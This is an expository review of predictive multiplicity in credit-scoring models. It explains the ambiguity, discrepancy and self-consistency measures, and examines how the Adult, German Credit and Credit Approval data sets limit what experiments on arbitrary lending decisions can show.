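# Arbitrary model choice in credit approval: evidence from the Adult, German Credit and Credit Approval data sets

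## How equally accurate models can disagree about an applicant

Credit scoring estimates how likely a loan applicant is to repay, based on facts about that person. Many lenders now use statistical models that learn to make this estimate from records of past customers. A lender could usually have built many other models that get about the same share of cases right, and those models do not always agree about a particular applicant. Whether someone gets the loan can then depend on which model the lender happened to adopt. Researchers call this disagreement between similarly accurate models predictive multiplicity, and they have measured it on public records, including three old and heavily used data sets named Adult, German Credit and Credit Approval.

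### From application to decision

Credit records don't measure creditworthiness directly. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) describes how developers usually predict something that data can measure instead, such as whether an applicant will default, meaning fail to repay. The developer collects past cases, each with a set of features (income, years in the current job, late payments) and a label for the outcome. Training searches among models of a chosen kind for one that makes few errors on these cases. To estimate how well the model will work on new applicants, the developer tries it on a test set of cases held back from training. Accuracy is the share of cases that the model gets right.

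Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, shows the mechanics. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total t into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Suppose a model gives +0.3 for each year in the job and −0.5 for each late payment. An applicant with four years and two late payments has a total of 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2, which becomes a score of 0.55. The score is the model's estimate of the probability that this person will repay. (Some models estimate the probability of default instead, and then a high score is bad news.)

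A score is not yet a decision. The lender also needs a decision threshold, the score above which it approves. The usual default is 0.5, but the threshold ought to depend on what mistakes cost. Approving someone with repayment probability p risks a loss on a bad loan with probability 1 − p, while refusing that person forgoes a good loan with probability p. The two expected costs balance at

threshold = (cost of a bad approval) / (cost of a bad approval + cost of a wrong refusal)

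which is the rule that Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, use. If a bad loan costs four times as much as a missed good one, the threshold is 4/5, and the applicant with 0.55 gets nothing.

A second model has slightly different weights: +0.2 for each year in the job and −0.6 for each late payment. The same applicant's total is now 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, which gives a score of 0.40. At a threshold of 0.5, the applicant gets the loan under the earlier model but not under this one. Someone with twelve years in the job and no late payments scores 0.97 under the earlier model and 0.92 under the second, and gets the loan either way. The choice of weights tends to matter most for applicants whose scores are near the threshold.

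### Why accuracy leaves individual decisions open

If two models are each 90% accurate on the same 100 applicants, each is wrong about ten. Because there are only two possible decisions, the models agree about an applicant when both are right or both are wrong. They disagree when only one of them is wrong.

The number of applicants on whom two equally accurate models disagree depends on how far their errors overlap. Suppose each model is wrong about ten of 100 applicants. If they are wrong about the same ten, they never disagree. If they share four errors, each has six of its own, so they disagree on twelve people. If they share none, they disagree on twenty. A lender that compares the models only by accuracy can't tell these cases apart. It also can't use accuracy to choose between the models for the people they disagree on, since each model is right about exactly half of them.

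Two models can disagree on at most a share of applicants equal to the sum of their error rates, and every limit on disagreement that follows is based on this. A lender can therefore reduce the problem, up to a point, by building a better model. But Black and colleagues point out that models often gain accuracy by becoming more complex, and a complex model has a more intricate boundary between approval and refusal, with more places where a small change in training can change an applicant's outcome. Actual disagreement can therefore rise even as better accuracy lowers the maximum.

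### From the Rashomon effect to predictive multiplicity

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) used the term "Rashomon Effect" for the fact that a class of models often contains many quite different members with about the same minimum error. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four people witness the same incident and tell very different stories about it in court.

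Breiman's main example was a regression, an equation that predicts a quantity from other variables. With 30 candidate variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and usually many of the resulting equations come within 1% of the best one's error. Breiman printed three of these, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. He found the same thing in his own experiments with other methods. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a decision tree (a model made of successive yes/no splits) that looked quite different but had almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, changing only the random starting weights, he got 32 distinct solutions of about equal quality.

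Breiman was worried about explanation. If three equations fit equally well but rely on different variables, a scientist cannot tell from any one of them which variables matter. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, writes that statisticians therefore cannot tell which model generated the data. This concern has little to do with how the choice of equation affects a particular person.

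Nearly two decades later, *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2020) brought that question to the front, coined the term "predictive multiplicity" and proposed ways to measure it. The focus on predictions matters because models can work differently inside yet make the same decisions, which Black and colleagues call procedural multiplicity. They cite a pair of credit-scoring models that give the same prediction for every case, though the explanation for one rests on gender and for the other on income and tax payments. An applicant might well object to the first model, but the choice between them would not change the outcome, whereas under predictive multiplicity it does.

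### Ambiguity and discrepancy

To measure the effect, one first has to say which models count as rivals. Marx and colleagues start from a baseline model h₀, the one with the lowest error R(h₀) among all models of a given kind H. They then admit every model of that kind whose error lies within a chosen margin ε:

S(ε) = { h in H : R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε }

The models that perform within a margin ε of the best one are called the set of good models, or Rashomon set. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers on the subject in *Systemizing Multiplicity* and found half a dozen names for this set. The margin is needed because the best model on past data may not be the best on future applicants, so ruling out another model over a trivial difference would be hard to defend. Marx and colleagues advise making ε large enough that the set probably includes the model that would perform best in use,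 for instance by estimating how much measured performance varies from sample to sample. Many studies simply use one percentage point.

Two measures then describe how much the choice within the set matters. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one other good model. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose prediction changes when the baseline model is replaced by one other good model. Write I(·) for 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, and let xᵢ stand for the features of person i among n people:

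ambiguity = (1/n) × Σᵢ max over h in S(ε) of I(h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ))

discrepancy = max over h in S(ε) of (1/n) × Σᵢ I(h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ))

Ambiguity and discrepancy differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision at least one good model would flip, and that model can be different for each person. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that any single good model would flip, so it can never exceed ambiguity.

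In an invented example, a lender has three models and ten applicants. Model A is the baseline. The lender has lent to all ten applicants, so it knows who repaid.

| Applicant | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Differs from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repaid | approve | approve | approve | none |
| 2 | repaid | approve | approve | approve | none |
| 3 | repaid | refuse | refuse | approve | C |
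| 4 | defaulted | refuse | refuse | refuse | none |
| 5 | repaid | approve | refuse | approve | B |
| 6 | repaid | approve | approve | approve | none |
| 7 | defaulted | approve | refuse | refuse | B and C |
| 8 | defaulted | refuse | refuse | approve | C |
| 9 | repaid | approve | approve | refuse | C |
| 10 | defaulted | approve | approve | approve | none |

Each model errs on three of the ten applicants, so all three are 70% accurate. Switching from A to B changes two decisions, for applicants 5 and 7. Switching from A to C changes four, for applicants 3, 7, 8 and 9. Discrepancy is the larger share of changed decisions, 40%. Ambiguity is the share of applicants whose decision changes in either switch, which is five people, or 50%. Neither measure counts applicant 10, whom all three models get wrong. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) warn in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin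 and local prediction variability* that models can agree and all be wrong, so checking only for disagreement misses such errors.

The error rate caps discrepancy. A rival in the set has an error of at most R(h₀) + ε, and two models can disagree on at most the sum of their errors, so

discrepancy ≤ 2 × R(h₀) + ε

Marx and colleagues prove this with the triangle inequality, which here amounts to the same count of errors. For a 90% accurate baseline and a margin of one point, the cap is 21% of applicants. Ambiguity has no such cap, as an artificial example of theirs shows. It has 100 data points and two yes/no features, with 25 points for each combination, and the outcome is positive when exactly one of the features is present. No linear model (one that adds up weighted features and applies a cut-off) can get all four combinations right. The four best models each get a different combination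 wrong. Any two of them therefore disagree on 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%, the most the cap allows at 25% error. But for each of the 100 points, some equally good model would flip the prediction, so ambiguity is 100%.

On real data, the discrepancy is usually well below the cap. On US records used to predict re-arrest, the best linear model that Marx and colleagues could fit had an error of 32.7%, which puts the cap at 66.4% for a one-point margin. They measured a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44%. Across eight such data sets, the ambiguity at that margin ranged from 4% to 53%.

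These numbers depend heavily on how one searches the set of good models. The set is usually far too large to list, so Marx and colleagues turned each measure into an optimisation problem. To find ambiguity, they took one person at a time, looked for the most accurate linear model that reverses the baseline's prediction for that person, and checked whether its error fell within the margin. For discrepancy, they looked for the model within the margin that agrees least with the baseline. They then tried a method that needs less computation on the same re-arrest records, fitting 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings and counting conflicts among the good ones. This gave an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. The simpler method can show that conflicts exist, but a low count from a few models is poor evidence that they are rare.

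Marx and colleagues defined their measures on the training data, but usage has loosened somewhat since 2020. For example, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) defines ambiguity on held-out cases and over the models actually collected. This is closer to what a new applicant would face, but it doesn't guarantee that the whole set of similarly accurate models has been searched.

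Both measures also do not consider the scores behind the decisions. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) construct two models that make the same yes/no predictions but give the same person risks of 9.3% and 40.0%. The models perform almost equally on the two usual tests of a score. Their AUCs are 0.88 and 0.89. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their average calibration errors, which measure the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, are 17% and 16%. A lender that refuses anyone above 20% risk would accept this person under one model and refuse them under the other, and a lender that sets interest rates by risk would charge them very different rates. Watson-Daniels and colleagues therefore adapt ambiguity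 and discrepancy to scores by counting a prediction as changed when it moves by at least a chosen amount.

### Disagreement and self-consistency

Ambiguity counts an applicant the same way whether one good model in a thousand would refuse them or half would. Telling these cases apart requires looking at what share of a group of models would refuse each applicant.

Suppose a share p of the models in some group approve a given applicant, and draw two of them at random. The pair conflicts if the one drawn first approves and the other refuses, which has probability p(1 − p), or if the reverse happens, which has the same probability. Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, double the total so that the scale has convenient ends:

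disagreement = 2 × Pr(two models decide differently) = 4p(1 − p)

It is 0 when all the models decide alike and 1 when they split evenly, so that drawing one model to make the decision would amount to flipping a coin. Cooper and colleagues work from the opposite event:

self-consistency = Pr(two models decide alike) = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

This runs from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. Since two models either decide alike or differently, the two probabilities add up to one, and it follows that

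disagreement = 2 × (1 − self-consistency)

In an experiment one has a finite number of models, B, of which B₁ approve and B₀ refuse. There are B(B − 1)/2 pairs, and B₀ × B₁ of them conflict. The estimate of self-consistency is then 1 − 2B₀B₁/(B(B − 1)), and that of disagreement is 4B₀B₁/(B(B − 1)). Kulynych and colleagues write theirs a little differently, as 4 × B/(B − 1) × p(1 − p) with p = B₁/B, which is the same number. Cooper and colleagues typically train 101 models. Here is what various splits come to:

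| Approve | Refuse | Self-consistency | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 91 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| 75 | 26 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 60 | 41 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| 51 | 50 | 0.495 | 1.01 |

Both measures change slowly near an even split. If 60 of 101 models approve and 41 refuse, which many people would call a clear majority, the calculation is 1 − (2 × 60 × 41)/(101 × 100) = 0.51, barely above the minimum, and disagreement is 0.97. Even a three-to-one majority has a disagreement of 0.77. The last row falls slightly outside the scale because the estimates compare only pairs of distinct models, an effect that shrinks as the number of models grows.

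About a hundred models give a rough estimate of how much models disagree about any one person. Kulynych and colleagues derive a worst-case formula by which 5,000 retrainings are enough to keep the error in this estimate to at most 0.08 with 95% probability. The number needed grows only slowly as the audit includes more people, because the same models can be used for everyone.

Neither measure involves the true outcome, so a training process can be perfectly self-consistent and always wrong about someone, as Cooper and colleagues note. But the error rate does limit how much models can disagree on average over many people. Singh and Castillo (2026) prove the tightest possible limit in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. If r models out of K misjudge a person, then r × (K − r) pairs disagree about that person. For a given average error, the total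 number of disagreeing pairs is largest when about the same number of models misjudge each person. Average self-consistency for a large group of models with average error e can therefore be no lower than about 1 − 2e(1 − e). With models that are 90% accurate on average, that is 0.82, equivalent to an average disagreement of 0.36. With just two models, the exact formula gives 0.80, which matches the earlier example of twenty applicants in a hundred.

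Singh and Castillo also checked how close real models come to this minimum level of agreement, using records of people released from prisons in Catalonia. Their 78 models had similar accuracy but weighted the features quite differently. Even so, two models drawn at random agreed 91% of the time, well above the guaranteed minimum. All 78 gave the same answer for nearly 70% of people, and the conflicts were concentrated among those close to the threshold. The models had to satisfy extra conditions, for example that no recorded risk factor could lower a score, and Singh and Castillo suspect that these conditions limited how much the models could disagree. So the existence of many good models does not by itself show that many individual decisions depend on which model is chosen, and the number of such decisions has to be measured.

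### Which models a study compares

These measures all describe a group of models, and studies assemble their groups differently, so a disagreement figure means little unless the group is specified.

Marx and colleagues compare all the near-best models of one kind. This is the only approach that requires about equal accuracy by definition. It tests the worst case, whether any good model could have decided otherwise. Finding that model may take a purpose-built search, and a lender following its ordinary routine might never have produced it. Ganesh and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that such studies miss conflicts that come from how developers collect and prepare the data, because they usually fix one kind of model and one cleaned-up data set in advance.

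Other studies run one training procedure on different samples. A lender's records are only one draw from the customers it might have had, and another year's customers would have produced a somewhat different model. Researchers rarely have data from those other years, so Cooper and colleagues use the bootstrap, which draws new training sets from the available one, with replacement. In one of their examples, 100 logistic regressions trained this way all gave the same prediction for one person but were split on another. An applicant with a disagreement near 1 has been unlucky, since the lender's procedure could as easily have produced the opposite decision. But the models on each side may not be equally good, because this design does not discard the weaker ones.

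Repeating the training on the same data with different random noise can also produce different models. Training often involves chance, such as the random starting weights in Breiman's neural network. Kulynych and colleagues study noise that developers add on purpose to satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a trained model reveals little about whether any one person's record was in the data. With logistic regression, this isolates the effect of chance, because without the noise there is a single best model. Kulynych and colleagues' measure does not require equal accuracy either, because selecting among several trained private models by accuracy would break the privacy guarantee.

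## What the Adult, German Credit and Credit Approval data sets record

Several of the main experiments on predictive multiplicity use the three data sets below. All are free to download from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, an archive that the University of California, Irvine, started in 1987. Nobody collected them to study arbitrary lending, and only German Credit records whether people repaid.

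| | Adult | German Credit | Credit Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48,842 survey respondents | 1,000 borrowers | 690 card applicants |
| Date | 1994 | 1973–75 | 1987 or earlier |
| Variables | 14 | 20 | 15, disguised |
| Positive label | income over $50,000 | kept to the loan contract | "+", probably approved |
| Share positive | 24% | 70% | 44.5% |
| Records with no gaps | 45,222 | 1,000 | 653 |

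### Why researchers use them

Adult and German Credit are well known because of research on algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated decisions treat groups of people equitably. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 papers on the subject from 2014 to mid-2021. Adult was the most used data set, appearing in 118 papers, followed by COMPAS, a set of US criminal records, and German Credit, which appeared in 35. Credit Approval is not among the nine data sets used in ten or more of the papers, probably because its variables are disguised and fairness researchers need to know people's sex or race.

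The earliest fairness paper on Adult that Ding, Hardt and colleagues found for *Retiring Adult* (2021) dates from 2009, and it used the data partly because they include attributes such as sex and race. Later researchers had good reason to keep using Adult, since they could compare new methods with older ones. Popular fairness software now offers Adult as a standard example. Fabris and colleagues see some merit in this, because familiar data from a real human process reassure readers that nobody invented them to suit the method, but they are sceptical of sweeping claims about the real world based on such data.

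Researchers still use Adult and German Credit despite the criticism. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes Adult, COMPAS and a corrected version of German Credit as a de facto benchmark, but adds newer census data because these data sets have known problems. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) builds on German Credit partly because it has a single realistic task and a manageable number of variables, while acknowledging that the data's age and sampling matter more for credit scoring.

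### Adult: who earned over $50,000

Adult consists of survey answers, which Ding and colleagues traced to the 1994 Current Population Survey, the source of the US government's monthly employment figures. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), Barry Becker extracted the records, keeping people over 16 who had worked at least some hours and had an income above $100. The variables include age, education, occupation, marital status, race and sex. Another variable, "fnlwgt", is a weight that the Census Bureau computes to make the sample representative of the population, not a fact about the person. A model that uses it as an input can change its prediction for someone because of a survey statistic.

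The label in the Adult data set records whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. According to the notes that Kohavi and Becker supplied with the data, 23.93% of people did. A model that predicts "no" for everybody is therefore 76% accurate, and a standard logistic regression reaches 85%.

Nobody in Adult applied for a loan. Researchers sometimes treat a high income as a stand-in for a good applicant, but a lender can check income with a payslip, and many people on modest incomes repay what they borrow. When two models give different predictions for a person in Adult, the predictions are of that person's income in 1994. These differences are still useful evidence about how models behave on records of people, but they don't measure the share of loan applicants whose result depends on the model.

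The $50,000 threshold is also oddly high. Median income in 1994 was $26,000, and Ding and colleagues put $50,000 at the 76th percentile of the whole population, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Because so few Black people and women earned more than $50,000, a model can be accurate for them by nearly always predicting a low income. The logistic regression was right for 91.4% of the Black people in the data and 92.7% of the women, though models are more often less accurate for disadvantaged groups.

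Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data from the original survey, which has each person's actual income, so that they could vary the income threshold. Their version has 49,531 rows, slightly more than Adult, because they could not reproduce one of Becker's filters. They moved the threshold in steps from $6,000 to about $70,000 and at each step trained a boosted model, which adds up many small decision trees. Both the model's accuracy and the gaps between groups changed substantially. Making the share of positive predictions equal across groups also reduced accuracy much more with the threshold near $25,000 than near $50,000. Ding and colleagues did not measure disagreement between models, but a threshold that changes accuracy also changes the cap on disagreement.

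The folktables software package provides replacements for Adult, built from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million US households a year. It offers five prediction tasks for every state and for each year from 2014 to 2018. The one closest to Adult, ACSIncome, keeps the $50,000 threshold and has 1.66 million people for 2018 alone. The boosted model was 80.8% accurate on ACSIncome, against 86.4% on the rebuilt 1994 data, so two such models could disagree on up to 38% of people, rather than 27%. The task is harder, presumably in part because far more people earned over $50,000 by 2018, about 37% of those in the data, so always guessing "no" is less accurate.

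ACSIncome is newer than Adult and includes many more high-earning women, but it has no more to do with lending. The other four ACS tasks are to predict whether someone has public health insurance, has moved house, has a job, or commutes for more than 20 minutes.

### German Credit: loans from the 1970s

German Credit records loans that a regional bank in southern Germany, most likely Hypo Bank, made between 1973 and 1975, according to Fabris and colleagues. Walter Häußler used the data in a doctoral thesis on credit scoring in the late 1970s, and they reached the UCI repository in 1994. The variables cover the customer's checking account, savings, job, housing and credit history, and the size, length and purpose of the loan. Borrowers are labelled "good" if they paid every instalment on time and "bad" otherwise, so "bad" can mean anything from a late payment to default.

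The German Credit data have 700 good loans and 300 bad ones. Whoever drew the sample included a much larger share of bad loans than the bank really had, to make the two classes more equal in size. Models trained on the sample therefore underestimate borrowers' chances of repaying. If, for illustration, only 5% of the bank's loans went bad, the odds of a good loan would be 19 to 1, about eight times the 7 to 3 in the sample. A borrower to whom a model gives a 0.55 chance of repaying has odds of 1.22 in the sample, which would become about 9.95 at the bank, or a 0.91 chance. The choice of model tends to matter most for borrowers near the decision threshold, and those near a threshold of 0.5 in an experiment may not be the ones near the bank's threshold.

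The costs of mistakes also imply a different threshold. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) specifies that classing a bad customer as good is five times worse than classing a good customer as bad. With these costs, the lender should approve only people whose chance of repaying is above 5/6 (0.83). Approving all 1,000 people would be 70% accurate and cost 1,500 units, while refusing them all would be 30% accurate and cost 700. A study that counts all errors equally therefore ranks models differently from a lender with these costs.

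For 25 years the data also came with a wrong code table. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping published a corrected version, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) reports "severe errors" in the old one. In the old table, the fourth code for the checking account means that the customer had none, but in the corrected table it means a balance of at least 200 marks. The codes for foreign workers were swapped, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers at a bank in southern Germany appeared to be German.

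The worst mistake concerns sex. The data combine it with marital status in one variable, and one code covers single men as well as women who are or have been married. The old table gives that code to women only. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022), which uses the original data, counts 310 women and 690 men. 310 is the number of loans with the mixed code, so an unknown number of the people counted as women are single men. Those counted as men include the 92 borrowers with the code for single women, the only people in the data known to be women. Fabris and colleagues found sex used the same way in several recent papers, years after Grömping's correction.

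The errors in the code table don't affect how often models disagree, because a model uses only the codes and makes the same predictions whatever meanings the table gives them. But they undermine explanations of why a model refused someone, and any comparison of men with women.

### The people the bank turned away

Every person in German Credit got a loan. A bank clerk had already judged them creditworthy, and nobody can know whether the people the clerk refused would have repaid. Häußler thought the bank could not get a representative sample without lending to everyone who asked.

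The gap can mislead a model. Suppose 100 applicants have been in their jobs for less than a year. The clerks lend to the 20 who make a good impression in the interview, and two of them default. That 10% default rate happens to match the rate among borrowers with long-standing jobs, so a model trained on these loans will learn that time in the job makes no difference. If 40% of the other 80 would have defaulted, the true rate for the whole group is 34%, but those 32 extra defaults never happened, so no data set includes them. The model can't correct for this, because the records don't include the impressions the clerks relied on.

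Feelders, le Loux and van 't Zand (1995) ran into the same problem when they trained models on personal loans at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, where a scoring system had already screened the applicants. They concluded that the data came from a different population than the one the bank cared about, and that this limited what anyone could infer from them. Fabris and colleagues note that the bias is smaller if the bank uses the model only after its clerks have screened applicants, since the model then scores the same kind of people it was trained on.

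Any rate of disagreement between models on German Credit therefore covers only people whom the bank had approved. Two models that perform equally well on them may treat refused applicants very differently, and no repayment record exists to show which model is right. Models probably disagree more about refused applicants, because the training data constrain their predictions less there, but German Credit cannot be used to test this.

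### Credit Approval: copying a bank's decisions

Credit Approval does include people who were turned down, but it probably doesn't record outcomes. *Credit Approval* (Quinlan, 1987) contains 690 credit card applications, with every name and value replaced by meaningless symbols to protect confidentiality. A variable might be "A9", with the values "t" and "f". The label is "+" for 307 people and "−" for 383. Values are missing from 37 records, and dropping these leaves 653. The repository also includes a version of the data with 14 variables, *Statlog (Australian Credit Approval)*, so results under the two names are not independent evidence.

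The repository's notes don't define the plus and minus labels. Nearly everyone reads them as "approved" and "refused". The best support for this reading is a passage from Quinlan's 1987 article, quoted in Coster's *Predicting Credit Card Approvals*, which describes applications supplied by a large bank, with "two decision classes". That isn't conclusive, because Quinlan was writing about decision trees and might have used the phrase for any label.

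Coster's student project also found a pattern that fits the usual reading. One yes/no variable on its own predicts the label with about 85% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing "−", and adding more variables did not improve on this. About 80% of people with one value of the variable have a plus, against 6% of those with the other. Coster calls the variable "prior default", which is a guess, but a split this sharp is what one would expect if the bank was largely following a rule.

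If the label is a decision, a model trained on it learns to reproduce the bank's decisions, and its accuracy is the share of applicants for whom it does so. If the bank refused people who would have paid their card bills, a perfectly accurate model would refuse them too. When two models disagree about an applicant, one of them matches the bank's decision, but the data don't show which is right about the applicant's ability to pay.

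German Credit records outcomes only for applicants who were approved. Credit Approval includes refused applicants but, as far as anyone can tell, doesn't record any outcomes. A lender that wanted outcomes for people it would normally refuse would have to approve some of them.

### What a test on 164 people can show

Both credit data sets are also very small. A study that trains on three quarters of the complete Credit Approval records and tests on the rest has 164 people in the test. The accuracy it measures depends on which 164 those happen to be. If a model's measured accuracy is a on n people, the usual approximate 95% interval for its true accuracy is

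a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

Intervals calculated like this contain the true value for about 95 in 100 random test sets. With an accuracy of 85% on 164 people, the square root is 0.028 and the interval extends 5.5 percentage points either way. The table compares this with the other two data sets, using round accuracies chosen for illustration.

| Test set | People | Measured accuracy | 95% interval |
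|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval, a quarter of the complete records | 164 | 85% | 79.5% to 90.5% |
| German Credit, a quarter | 250 | 75% | 69.6% to 80.4% |
| Adult, the repository's own test set | 16,281 | 85% | 84.5% to 85.5% |

The Adult test set has about a hundred times as many people as the Credit Approval one, and its interval is ten times narrower.

Comparing two models on the same people is a bit more precise, because the people they agree on don't affect the difference between them. Suppose two models disagree on 16 of the 164 applicants, and model A is right on 12 of them and model B on the other four. If both get 130 of the remaining applicants right, A has 142 correct answers (86.6%) and B has 134 (81.7%). If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split of 12 to 4 or worse, in either direction, would turn up about 8% of the time. By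 the usual 5% standard, this gap of almost five points is not enough to tell the models apart.

When models are called equally accurate on a test like this, the test may simply have been too small to tell them apart. The common margin of one percentage point amounts to one extra error on 164 people, and two on a quarter of German Credit. If two models conflict on a tenth of applicants, it takes about 3,800 test cases to distinguish a measured gap of one point from chance, and even then a true gap of that size would be detected only about half the time. A test of 3,800 cases would be nearly four times the size of German Credit and more than five times the size of Credit Approval.

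How much this weakens the case for arbitrariness depends on the claim being made. A lender with only 653 records has no good evidence for preferring one of these models, so its choice is unsupported for the applicants on whom the models disagree. But a researcher can't conclude that the models are equally good. With 10,000 more records, one of them might have turned out to be five points better, giving the lender a reason to choose it.

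The measured disagreement is also uncertain. If two models conflict on 10% of the 164 people, the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 15%. Researchers often repeat the split many times and average the results so that the result doesn't depend on one particular split, but every split draws on the same 653 applications. Larger sets of loan records exist and allow much finer comparisons.

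## Retraining the same model on Adult and German Credit

To test how far predictions on Adult and German Credit depend on the choice of model, researchers have kept the method fixed, changed something that should not matter, and retrained. They have removed one person's record from the training data, changed the random numbers that training starts from, or drawn a new training sample. A flipped prediction in German Credit changes a borrower's rating between good and bad risk, while in Adult it moves someone's predicted income across $50,000, which has no direct bearing on a loan.

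### Removing one person's record

Suppose a bank would approve an applicant if a stranger's old loan were in its training data, and would refuse them if it weren't. Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, measured how often a result depends on a stranger in this way. For a person x, they define leave-one-out unfairness (LUF) as the largest change in the probability of any prediction k when training leaves out one record i:

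LUF(x) = max over i and k of | Pr(h(x) = k) − Pr(h₋ᵢ(x) = k) |

Here h is the model trained on every record and h₋ᵢ is the model trained without record i. The probabilities come from random choices during training. Black and Fredrikson fixed those choices by using the same starting weights each time and turning off random variation in the graphics processor, so each probability was either 0 or 1. LUF is then 1 for anyone whose prediction changes when some record is left out and 0 for everyone else, and its average is the share of people affected.

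Finding everyone whose prediction changes when one training record is removed would require training one new model per record, or about 15,000 models for Adult. Black and Fredrikson instead picked 100 records at random, trained a neural network without each one in turn, and compared its predictions with those of a baseline network. Each removal changed at least one other person's prediction. About 7% of people in German Credit and 10% in Adult got a different prediction from at least one of the 100 retrained networks. These shares are minimums, because removing other records might have changed more people's predictions. The baseline networks were 75.0% accurate on German Credit and 84.2% on Adult.

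In one case on Adult, removing a person from the training data changed the prediction for someone with little in common with him. He was a 39-year-old man who had left school after the 11th grade and worked in the service industry. When he was in the training data, the network predicted, with a score of 0.87, that a self-employed 51-year-old woman with a bachelor's degree earned more than $50,000. Without him, it predicted that she did not. Removing him changed 603 predictions in all, about 2% of the data set.

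On both data sets, retraining flipped far fewer predictions for linear models than for neural networks, and only for people whose scores lay within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold. Retraining the networks could flip much more confident predictions. On most of the five data sets in the study, many of the affected people had a confidence above 0.9, although on Adult flips became less common as confidence rose. Closeness to the threshold is therefore a better guide to unstable predictions for linear models than for neural networks, and a lender using a network can't find all the unstable cases by looking for middling scores.

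The networks were only slightly more accurate than the linear models. The linear models were 74.5% accurate on German Credit and 84.0% on Adult, within half a point of the networks on both.

Black and Fredrikson also tried a deeper network on Adult, which raised the share of affected people by nearly ten percentage points. Adversarial training, which penalises a network for changing its prediction when someone alters the inputs slightly, nearly tripled the share on German Credit and raised it to about 25% on Adult. The shares varied somewhat with the random seed, but none of the network designs they tried got rid of the problem.

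Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a model, does put a ceiling on it. Black and Fredrikson prove that under such a guarantee

LUF(x) ≤ e^ε − 1 + δ

where ε and δ are the settings of the guarantee and smaller values are stricter. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, removing a record can shift the probability of any prediction by at most about 10.5 percentage points. At ε = 1 the formula gives more than 100 points, so it rules nothing out. The ceiling also applies only to probabilities, and the noise that developers add to achieve it is another source of chance in each person's result.

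How much of the flipping comes from the missing person is less certain. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, notes that predictions for one person can vary a lot between training runs on identical data, which makes the effect of a single record hard to isolate. Estimating that effect to within σ takes on the order of 1/σ² models, so a precision of one percentage point would need roughly 10,000 models for one record. Fixing the random choices avoids training so many models, but the result then holds only for those choices. Removing a record probably also changes the order in which the network processes the others, which could flip predictions by itself. The difference would matter little to an applicant who lost a loan this way, since neither cause has anything to do with them.

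### Changing the random seed

A random seed is a number that determines a program's pseudorandom choices, including a neural network's starting weights. Nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained 500 networks on each data set with different seeds, and another 500 each trained with one record left out. They drew 24 networks at random from a group of 500 and counted the people for whom the 24 did not all make the same prediction. They repeated the draw ten times and averaged the counts.

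| | German Credit | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction flips when one of 100 records goes missing (Black and Fredrikson) | about 7% | about 10% |
| Any conflict among 24 networks, one record missing from each (Black, Leino and Fredrikson) | 26.2% | 6.3% |
| Any conflict among 24 networks with different seeds (Black, Leino and Fredrikson) | 57.0% | 8.7% |

Networks trained with different seeds disagreed about some 114 of the 200 people in the German Credit test set. Networks trained with a record missing averaged 72.9% accuracy on German Credit, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and 84.3% on Adult, with a standard deviation of less than a tenth of a point. Ordinary majority votes among networks with different seeds were about 75% accurate on German Credit and 84% on Adult.

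A person counts toward the 57% if even one of the 24 networks disagrees with the others. If 1% of all possible networks would disagree with the majority about someone, a draw of 24 would include at least one of them 21% of the time. If 10% would, the chance rises to 92%. The 57% therefore includes many people on whom nearly all the networks agree, along with some for whom changing the seed is like tossing a coin.

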